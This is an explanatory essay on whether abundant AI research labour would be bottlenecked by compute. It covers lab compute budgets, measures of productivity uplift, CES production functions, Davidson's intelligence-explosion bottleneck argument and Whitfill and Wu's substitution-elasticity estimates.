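# How cheap AI labour would change AI research: compute as a bottleneck and the search for new architectures

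## What goes into AI research, and what would make labour cheap?

Research and development in artificial intelligence (AI R&D) is the work of finding better ways to build AI systems and then building them. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work at the leading edge. They train large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training sets these parameters through small corrections over a large amount of data. The work needs both people, who think, plan and write code, and computer chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which are used to test ideas and train the finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes these two inputs as dependent on each other, because staff can't tell their good ideas from their bad ones without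 computing power (compute, for short), and chips are useless for research without ideas to test.

AI systems now supply part of the research labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But if AI systems keep taking on more of the work, research labour could become cheap while chips stay expensive.

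An early discussion of what that would mean for AI research took place in January 2025 on the forum LessWrong. The software engineer snewman, best known for Writely, which became Google Docs, had posted *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, about how to tell whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work) is a few years away or much further off. In the comments, the discussion turned to a narrower problem. Suppose AI makes an AI research team 2, 10 or 50 times as productive. How far would compute then hold the team back? How could the organisation change its activities once labour costs less relative to compute? And would the change let it explore more of the architecture space, the set of possible designs for a neural network?

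### The path of one idea

A new attention layer is one example of what AI researchers try to design. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token (a word or a piece of one) draw on information from the tokens before it. The number of operations in standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers keep looking for versions that need fewer.

A researcher first reads about earlier attempts and works out on paper how many operations the new layer would save and what information it might lose. This takes days or weeks of the researcher's time and almost no compute. The researcher then codes and debugs the layer, often along with a low-level routine that makes it run fast on a GPU. This stage includes short checks on a GPU, but nearly all the cost is still labour.

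The first real use of compute is a small test. The researcher trains two small networks on the same data, identical except for the layer, and compares how well each predicts text that neither has seen. The price is easy to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, convert the arithmetic of a training run into money like this:

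cost = operations ÷ (the chip's peak operations per second × the share of that peak actually reached × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for this work, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it reaches 30 per cent of that, the run takes about 112 GPU-hours, or $225 at $2 an hour. If the researcher tries the old and the new layer at five settings each, the ten runs cost about $2,250. Somebody also has to set up the runs, restart the ones that fail and interpret the results. A week of that person's time, at $500,000 a year, costs nearly $10,000, so at this size labour costs more than compute.

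That reverses quickly as experiments grow. An advantage in a small model may disappear in a large one, so the laboratory repeats the comparison at larger sizes. Each step up uses ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and so a hundred times the operations. A single run costs $22,500 at the first step and about $2.2 million at the second. The code hardly changes between steps, so the labour cost stays roughly level while the compute cost rises a hundredfold each time. The last step is a near-frontier experiment, a test run close in size to the largest current models.

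If the layer survives, its results go to other people. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how successful experiments go to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. The main run comes next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, running 60,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $346 million. Engineers have to keep such a run going, but their pay is negligible compared with the cost of the chips.

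Cognitive labour is the reading, planning, coding and interpretation along this path, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test the idea, from the debugging runs to the near-frontier experiment. Training compute is used for the main training of a model that the company means to use or release.

The goal of the research process is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. Barnett (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a laboratory doubles its training compute in a year when its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold.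 An attention layer that reaches the same performance with 10 per cent less compute raises effective compute by about 11 per cent.

Barnett also points out that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because researchers need experiments to develop and check new methods. In the attention layer example, cheap labour would help most with the proposal, the code and the small tests, but would do little to lower the price of the later tests.

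### Where the compute goes

One might guess that the main training runs consume most of a laboratory's research compute. In the cases with usable figures they don't.

The best-documented year is OpenAI's 2024. Epoch AI used press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and $1.8 billion on inference, which is running finished models for users. The $5 billion includes $3 billion for training compute and a research item that the reports gave as $1 billion "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion; a longer schedule would have raised the total. Epoch AI combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company separated them.

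Final training runs of released models took only about $500 million of this, or 9.6 per cent, by Denain and Wu's figures. The other $4.5 billion, nine times the cost of the final runs, is an upper limit on spending on experiment compute, because it also paid for synthetic training data and for models that OpenAI never released.

These numbers are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections, and the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. The final runs also probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the dollars, because chips that run experiments stand idle more often, between jobs or after a crash, than chips in a carefully tuned final run.

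MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, show a similar pattern. When they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed R&D compute spending of $141 million and $216 million respectively, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess at the training cost of its Hailuo 02 video model. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. Three companies are too few, and the estimates too uncertain, to establish a general rule, but all three companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the models they released.

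Anthropic is the most recent case and by far the largest. Its filing for a stock-market listing lists compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Spending is also growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

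Compute allocation is also one of three measurements that Anthropic began publishing in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are the share of AI R&D that AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents, the AI systems that work through tasks on their own. Anthropic expects all these numbers to change if laboratories agree to slow development, so the current ones reflect a company racing its competitors.

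### What "cheap relative to compute" means

Labour is cheap relative to compute when an hour of work costs much less than the compute used to try out the ideas it produces. In a quick calculation in the LessWrong thread, giving one researcher 2,000 GPUs all year at $2 per GPU per hour costs 2,000 × $2 × 24 × 365, or $35,040,000. A researcher paid $1 million a year costs less than 3 per cent of that.

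Two thousand GPUs per researcher is generous by the standards of 2024. If OpenAI had divided its $4.5 billion evenly among a thousand researchers (a round number for illustration), each would have had about 257 GPUs, costing $4.5 million a year. The figure looks less generous by late 2026. Half of Anthropic's spending at its third-quarter rate is close to $20 billion a year, which would pay for 2,000 GPUs each for about 570 people.

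An AI agent costs far less than either the researcher or the researcher's chips. A laboratory that runs its own models pays for an agent in GPU time, so its cost can be estimated at the same $2 an hour per GPU. An agent with an H100 to itself all year costs $17,520. Large models need several chips at once, but even a dedicated server of eight costs about $140,000 a year, or 0.4 per cent of the researcher's compute bill. Sharing reduces the cost further, since one set of chips normally serves many agents at the same time. The agent also works 8,760 hours a year, while a person works perhaps 2,000, so it costs $16 an hour on its own server, against $500 for the researcher on $1 million a year.

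The comparison assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, which may not be true for choosing research directions. It also counts the cost of only one agent, but laboratories run many, and enough of them will be a serious expense. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November sequel to the September report, tracks the company's internal agent usage relative to its human labour costs. One participant in the LessWrong thread nevertheless expected a laboratory with very capable agents to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the agents.

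Cheap AI labour would change research even where a well-equipped researcher's pay is already under 3 per cent of the bill and cutting it would save almost nothing. One reason is that researchers are scarcer than their salaries suggest. A company cannot hire ten times as many people who understand its models by next month, at any wage, but it can start ten times as many agents, so cheap labour here mainly means plentiful labour. The other reason is that in small tests a person's week costs several times as much as the chips, so cheap labour would make it worth running tests that were not worth anyone's time before.

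Unlike human labour, AI labour runs on the same chips as the experiments. If the researcher with 2,000 GPUs gives 100 of them to agents, at one GPU per agent, the agents work 876,000 hours a year, as many as 438 people would, and the experiments lose 5 per cent of their compute. This is well worth doing at first, but less so once the agents have more ideas than the remaining 1,900 GPUs can test.

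### Four meanings of "faster"

Claims about how much AI speeds up research often don't specify what has become faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the company's tests of the model, reported a fourfold productivity uplift based on a staff survey. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that this figure could mean several quite different things, and distinguishes them. A hypothetical team shows how much they can differ.

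| Measure | What it asks | Value for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would all staff have to work, without AI, to match the help AI gives them? | 1.5 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times larger would the staff have to be, without AI, to match that help? | 2.5 |
| Speed-up on current tasks | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 4 |
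| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the output, such as lines of code, came from AI? | 90 per cent |

Each member of the team works 40 hours a week, 20 of them on code and 20 on reading, meetings and thinking. Last week agents wrote 90 per cent of the lines of code. Writing all the code by hand would have taken each person 140 hours. With the other 20 hours, the week's work would have taken 160 hours instead of 40, so the speed-up on current tasks is 4.

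But without agents nobody would have done all of it. Much of the code was for extra charts, spare tests and single-use tools, which people ask for because they now take almost no effort. If the useful code would have taken 40 hours to write by hand, then AI let each person do 60 hours' worth of useful work in 40, which is equivalent to everybody working 1.5 times as fast. To get the same help by hiring, the team would have to grow by more than half, because newcomers need briefing and some steps cannot start until others finish. If each newcomer adds a third of what an existing member does, the team must grow to 2.5 times its size.

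The AI share in the table's last row cannot be converted into any of the other measures. An AI share of 90 per cent leaves people with a tenth of the coding, but this team's serial labour acceleration is 1.5, not 10. Redwood Research treats serial labour acceleration as one of the most useful measures to track, with good reason, because it counts only the help that staff would miss and already allows for people choosing different work when they have AI. But nobody can observe it, so somebody has to judge how much faster the staff would need to be to do as well without AI, and most of the evidence so far comes from asking them.

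None of the four is the speed of AI progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That increase can reflect extra compute as well as extra labour. OpenAI also warns that it expects bottlenecks elsewhere to keep overall progress slower than its own counts of code and experiments suggest.

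The same gap came up in the LessWrong thread. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half waiting for training runs because their company is short of compute. If they become ten times as fast at coding, a ten-hour job takes five and a half hours, with half an hour of coding and five hours of waiting. Output rises by about 80 per cent rather than tenfold. The reply in the thread was that people who had become ten times as fast would rearrange their work to wait less.

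## How much does progress speed up if only labour grows?

The reply in the LessWrong thread, that faster coders would rearrange their work to wait less, implies that extra labour can partly replace compute. If only labour grows, the speed-up depends mainly on how far labour can replace compute. Economists have a standard formula with a parameter for how easily one input replaces another.

### The CES function

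A production function relates the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. The CES function ("constant elasticity of substitution") is much older than modern AI: *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) traces the two-input version to work by Solow in 1956 and Arrow and colleagues in 1961. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is cognitive labour and K is experiment compute. All three equal 1 today, so L = 10 means ten times today's labour, and Y = 3 means algorithms improve three times as fast as now.

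The weight on labour is a, a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on compute is 1 − a. At today's starting point, a is also the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If a is 0.55, then 1 per cent more labour speeds up progress by 0.55 per cent.

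The adjustable exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives left and right shoes as an example of σ = 0, because one is no use without the other, and butter and margarine as an example of a very large σ, because they do nearly the same job. When σ is below 1 (and so ρ is negative), the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who later tried to estimate σ for AI companies, use the same function in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

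At exactly ρ = 0 the formula breaks down, because 1/ρ has no value. But as ρ gets closer to 0, the formula gets closer to a simpler one, the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = L^a × K^(1 − a)

Here the elasticity is constant, so with a = 0.55, doubling labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, whether the laboratory starts with today's labour or a thousand times as much.

Both functions have constant returns, so doubling labour and compute together doubles progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why that may be wrong for research. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. The assumption is safer if L stands for serial labour acceleration. If everyone at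 a company worked twice as fast and had twice the compute, they would do two days' research in one. Even then the assumption is only approximate, because doubling the number of chips is not the same as doubling their speed.

### A ceiling on speed

Suppose ρ is −0.5 and compute stays at 1. L^ρ is then 1 divided by the square root of L, which is 0.1 when L is 100 and 0.01 when L is 10,000. As labour grows, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term:

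Y → [(1 − a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K

With compute held at K = 1, extra labour can raise the speed of progress to at most (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times today's pace. For a = 0.55 and ρ = −0.5, this limit is 0.45^(−2), or about 4.9. The limit is proportional to compute, so doubling compute doubles it.

The coders in the LessWrong thread fit the formula exactly, with a = 0.5 and ρ = −1. Tenfold labour gives a speed-up of [0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5]^(−1) = 1.82, the same 80 per cent gain as before. The speed-up can't exceed 2, because even instant coding would leave the five hours of waiting.

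The table shows the pace of algorithmic progress, as a multiple of today's, for a = 0.55 and fixed compute. It includes the 2-, 10- and 50-fold increases in labour from the original question.

| ρ | σ | 2 × labour | 10 × | 50 × | 100 × | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 1.46 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 12.6 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.45 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 54 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
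| −1 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

When labour doubles, ρ hardly matters, because progress speeds up by a factor of between 1.38 and 1.46 across the values of ρ. That gap is far too small to detect in a real laboratory, so a modest speed-up today is almost no evidence about the maximum possible speed-up. When labour grows a hundredfold, the largest speed-up is nearly six times the smallest.

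A ceiling can also be too far away to matter. At ρ = −0.2, it would take about 37,500 times today's labour to reach even half of the 54-fold maximum, and a laboratory would notice diminishing returns long before it came near the limit. At ρ = −0.5, by contrast, a hundred times today's labour already brings progress to about 80 per cent of its maximum, and another 1 per cent of labour adds only 0.11 per cent to progress.

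### From faster research to faster AI progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put numbers on the relationship in April 2026, in his response to Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity uplift. He thinks AI research is closer to Cobb–Douglas than to a CES function with a low ceiling, and his rough formula is:

algorithmic progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

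He offers the formula for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and accepts that it might be badly wrong beyond that. With compute fixed, the second term is 1, so a fourfold serial labour acceleration makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast.

AI progress also comes from larger training runs, and speeding up researchers doesn't directly make those runs larger. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to growth in training compute. Only algorithmic progress speeds up, by a factor of 2.15, so overall progress is (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 times as fast, which he gives as about 1.75. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which would take a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3. The imaginary team with a serial labour acceleration of 1.5 would get 25 per cent more algorithmic progress and 17 per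 cent more progress overall.

Kwa applies the same exponents to R&D alone and finds that doubling its speed takes a 3.5-fold acceleration. The 5.3-fold figure is higher only because the progress to be doubled also includes the contribution of larger training runs. Both calculations leave out growth in experiment compute, which would add to the speed-up.

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers quite different ones somewhat plausible. With 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, a fourfold acceleration of labour gives 2.6 times the algorithmic progress and 2.1 times the overall progress, and a 3.7-fold acceleration is enough to double the overall pace. With 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, a fourfold acceleration gives only 1.5 times the algorithmic progress and 1.3 times the overall progress, and doubling the overall pace takes about a 21-fold acceleration. The acceleration needed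 to double AI progress therefore differs nearly sixfold between the two cases, even before considering any ceiling.

One way to choose an exponent is from spending, because under Cobb–Douglas an organisation that divides its budget optimally spends a share on each input equal to that input's exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this rule to research in general: labour accounts for about 70 per cent of R&D spending in US government data, which suggests an exponent of 0.7. The same rule gives a much lower exponent for an AI company. A researcher who is paid $1 million a year and uses $4.5 million of compute, the average in the earlier OpenAI illustration, accounts for 18 per cent of the combined cost. But the rule holds only if the company can buy as much of either input as it likes at the going price. No company can do that with experienced AI researchers, so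 their share of spending probably understates the value of adding more of their labour.

Kwa's forecasting model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), is also Cobb–Douglas, but labour has only 12 to 35 per cent of the combined exponent. If the exponents add up to 1, tenfold labour makes research between 1.3 and 2.2 times as fast, compared with Greenblatt's 3.5. Part of the gap arises because Kwa's figure applies to the amount of labour and Greenblatt's to its speed. If having ten times as many workers were equivalent to making the existing staff three times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would give 1.8, which is within Kwa's range.

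The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, instead uses a CES function with a median ρ of about −0.15 and a plausible range that includes 0. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, told Kwa that Cobb–Douglas implausibly implies infinite progress from infinite compute and a fixed staff. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible. He also thinks the choice of function matters little in practice, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models.

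As Greenblatt understands the AI Futures model, doubling overall progress requires a serial labour acceleration of about 8x, while his own calculation gives 5.3x. Changing only ρ in his calculation, to −0.15, raises the requirement to about 5.9x, so most of the gap must come from other constants.

The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also separates two kinds of labour that a single L combines. Automated coding lets a project run experiments faster, but it helps less as compute for experiments runs short. Better research taste, meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, increases what the project learns from each one. An AI system with excellent taste could therefore speed up research at a laboratory whose chips were already fully used, while another thousand fast coders might not.

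Anthropic is much more pessimistic about how far extra labour speeds up progress. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift the company was seeing, or about 40-fold if the fourfold figure is used. Greenblatt's formula predicts that a 40-fold serial labour acceleration would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast. For the formula to give only a doubling, with *a* still at 0.55, ρ would have to be about −0.8, which is a severe compute bottleneck. But the fourfold figure may not measure serial labour acceleration, so it's hard to read Anthropic's estimate as evidence of a low ceiling on what labour alone can achieve.

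### The compute-bottleneck objection

The best-known statement of the case that scarce compute would tightly limit the speed-up is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining process in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Davidson regards the shortage of compute as the best objection to the idea, but he mostly rejects the case for a tight limit.

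He first puts the objection informally. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Clever staff can use it better, but once they have made their experiments as efficient as possible, more staff won't help. Progress then slows down, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more experiments, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

The second version uses the CES function and builds on an argument from Epoch AI. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so Epoch AI pointed to other parts of the economy, where labour and capital are often complements. One estimate of σ for US manufacturing is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. With that ρ and equal weights on labour and compute, Davidson gets a maximum speed of about 6 times today's. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between about 2 and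 100 times today's speed.

The ceiling depends on the weights as well as ρ. At ρ = −0.2, Davidson's equal weights give a ceiling of 32, while a labour weight a of 0.55 gives 54. An argument about the ceiling therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows to within 0.05, although the same small change in a hardly affects the result for tenfold labour.

### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

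Davidson has some doubts about the borrowed estimates of ρ. Economists find ρ hard to measure, and their data often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and Davidson calls extrapolating that far "truly heroic". Studies of longer periods also tend to find values of ρ nearer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggests one explanation. If a factory doubles its workers but keeps the same machines, people get in each other's way at first, but the owner later finds methods that suit the new mix. Fast AI workers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks instead of years.

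The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, rather than as good as its median employee. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern a kind of improvement that manufacturing data barely cover.

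A more fundamental objection is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability on the same chips. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, even though the supply of chips is fixed. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays fixed because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller tests. He adds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck.

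Abundant labour might also open up routes to progress that need few large experiments, such as better software around existing models. If any of these routes works, progress will continue even if the others are short of compute.

Davidson derives his own estimate of ρ from how much he thinks research could speed up. He imagines a company that receives trillions of superintelligent researchers today but no new chips. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run more tests at small scale and optimise every piece of software. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, he finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and a maximum below 30 times somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which with his equal weights means a maximum of at least 32 times today's pace, and possibly no maximum. Because his view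 of the maximum determines ρ, someone who finds a maximum of 5 times believable can run the same calculation and get a strongly negative ρ.

In the comments on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt added an argument from history. Between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while the human labour behind frontier research grew by three or four. Further compute kept helping throughout. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a hard limit and further compute should have stopped helping.

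Davidson found this convincing against the simple CES model, but not against one that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. He guesses that the number of such experiments a laboratory can run has stayed flat or fallen a little, while labour, adjusted for quality and duplicated work, has grown perhaps tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, a change of that size would make experiments scarcer without halting research, and he thinks that roughly matches what happened. This reply weakens his own earlier point, because if a moderate bottleneck fits the past decade's record, steady algorithmic progress over that time can't rule one out.

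In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the maximum speed by first asking what would happen with less labour. They imagine NormalCorp, a future AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers who work for a year. SlowCorp has the same total compute but only 800 staff of median quality, who work for a week. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of its year or less. AutomatedCorp also has the same total compute, but its 200,000 workers are as good as the world's best and get fifty years of working time. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows progress by at least a factor of ten, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least as much. Their best guess is a factor of about 20.

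The CES function shows what that guess requires. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff, and they have 50 times as long to work. The essay discounts the extra staff steeply, to an effective factor of about 3, so the total is roughly 160 times the labour before any allowance for quality. With a = 0.55, that gives about 16 times the progress under Cobb–Douglas and about 9 times at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.5, the ceiling of 4.9 rules out anything close to 20, however good the workers are. Anyone who believes in a low ceiling therefore has to reject the symmetry and hold that AI companies happen to be near the point where more labour stops helping, which is possible but would be a considerable coincidence.

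Davidson ultimately put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. He defined it as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He expects a bottleneck to matter little at first because he thinks values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown by around five orders of magnitude. Under his own formula, however, the results seem to diverge sooner. With equal weights, a thousand times the labour makes progress about 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, but only about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2.

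## Can labour stand in for compute?

In principle, labour can replace compute completely. Training a neural network consists of multiplications and additions, so enough workers could run an experiment in their heads. Davidson gives this example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He thinks it came from Greenblatt, and he accepts that it wouldn't work in practice. A billion people doing one operation a second would need about 3,800 years for one small run of the attention test described earlier. Real researchers save compute mainly by designing better experiments, and σ measures how far such savings can go. The values of σ discussed so far come from factories or from Davidson's sense of how fast research could get.

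There have been a few attempts to do better with data from AI itself. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (2022), estimated how research on two computer-vision tasks turns labour and computing equipment into new ideas. They found AI research notably more capital-intensive than traditional R&D. That result concerns the weight of compute and leaves σ open, because an input can matter a great deal and still be easy to replace. In 2025 Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to estimate σ for the leading AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

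### Inferring σ from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that will produce a given amount of research. Under the CES function, the mix then follows relative prices:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. With σ = 0, the company buys no more compute per employee, and pay takes a larger share of its budget. With σ = 1, it buys twice as much compute per employee and the budget split stays the same. With σ above 1, it buys more than twice as much, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. So σ is the slope of a line through the data, with w/r on one axis and K/H on the other, both on logarithmic scales.

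The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Anthropic and DeepSeek appear only in the last few years. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, and compute prices come from the rental rates of the GPUs that each company was probably using, adjusted for their speed. Wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit come from financial statements. Whitfill and Wu filled in the other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The regression compares each company mainly with itself over time, so permanent differences in productivity between companies don't affect the slope.

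With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

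In the CES function of the previous section, with a labour weight of 0.55 and fixed compute, ten times as much labour makes progress about five times as fast if σ = 2.58, and adding more labour can speed it up without limit. If σ = 0 and the number of experiments is fixed, ten times as much labour adds nothing.

### Why one change of definition reverses the answer

The same accounts can support both conclusions. An imaginary company starts by spending $10 million a year on research staff and $10 million on research compute. Some years later, wages are unchanged, an operation costs a tenth as much, and the company spends $10 million on staff and $40 million on compute. It now buys 40 times as many operations per employee after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is ln 40 ÷ ln 10, or 1.6, and labour and compute look like substitutes.

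Meanwhile, the company's largest training run has grown a hundredfold. Even at the lower price per operation, an experiment of that size costs ten times what it used to, so the company can run only 0.4 times as many, although it spends four times as much. Experiments have become ten times more expensive relative to staff, but the number per employee has fallen by only 60 per cent. Measured this way, σ is −ln 0.4 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.4, and the inputs look like complements.

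The real companies did much the same. Their spending shifted from staff to compute while operations became cheaper and frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. If compute should be measured in operations, the companies were buying more of something that had become cheaper, but if it should be measured in experiments, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

So the estimate of σ depends on how far small tests can predict the results of large ones, which can't be determined from budgets. Whitfill and Wu include small tests in their formula. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier size is as informative as a full-sized one, the company gets a thousand times as many useful experiments from the same compute. They treat this multiplier as fixed, in which case its size doesn't affect σ. But better extrapolation from small tests is one of the main things that abundant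 labour might provide. If AI researchers could raise the multiplier from 1,000 to 10,000, their labour would yield ten times as many near-frontier experiments from the same compute, even if σ between labour and experiments were zero.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which nobody outside the companies can observe. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the near-frontier estimate in particular badly wrong. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same every year by assumption, so the estimate depends only on variation in headcounts and prices.

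This also introduces a bias. The near-frontier regression controls for training compute, which also determines research compute, the variable the regression is meant to explain. Errors in the training compute figures therefore appear on both sides of the equation and look like a real relationship. If σ is really above zero, these errors pull the estimate down and can push it below zero, which may partly explain the impossible negative values.

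The errors in the compute data are probably large. Whitfill and Wu added up the compute of each company's known models. One commenter on the forum version pointed out that this puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that undercounting doesn't bias σ as long as its degree is unrelated to relative prices, although it should make readers less certain of the result. That condition may well fail, because companies have become more secretive and run far more unreleased models than in 2016, so the undercount has probably grown over the same years in which compute became cheaper.

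Whitfill and Wu also tried other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The row on local wages addresses endogeneity, the possibility that the prices in the regression partly result from what they are supposed to explain. If AI researchers became more productive for some unrelated reason, companies would pay them more and also give each of them more chips, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used general wages for skilled workers in each company's area, which affect what the company pays but shouldn't affect how AI research works. The results hardly changed, though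 local wages are a slightly weak predictor by the usual standard in the near-frontier version.

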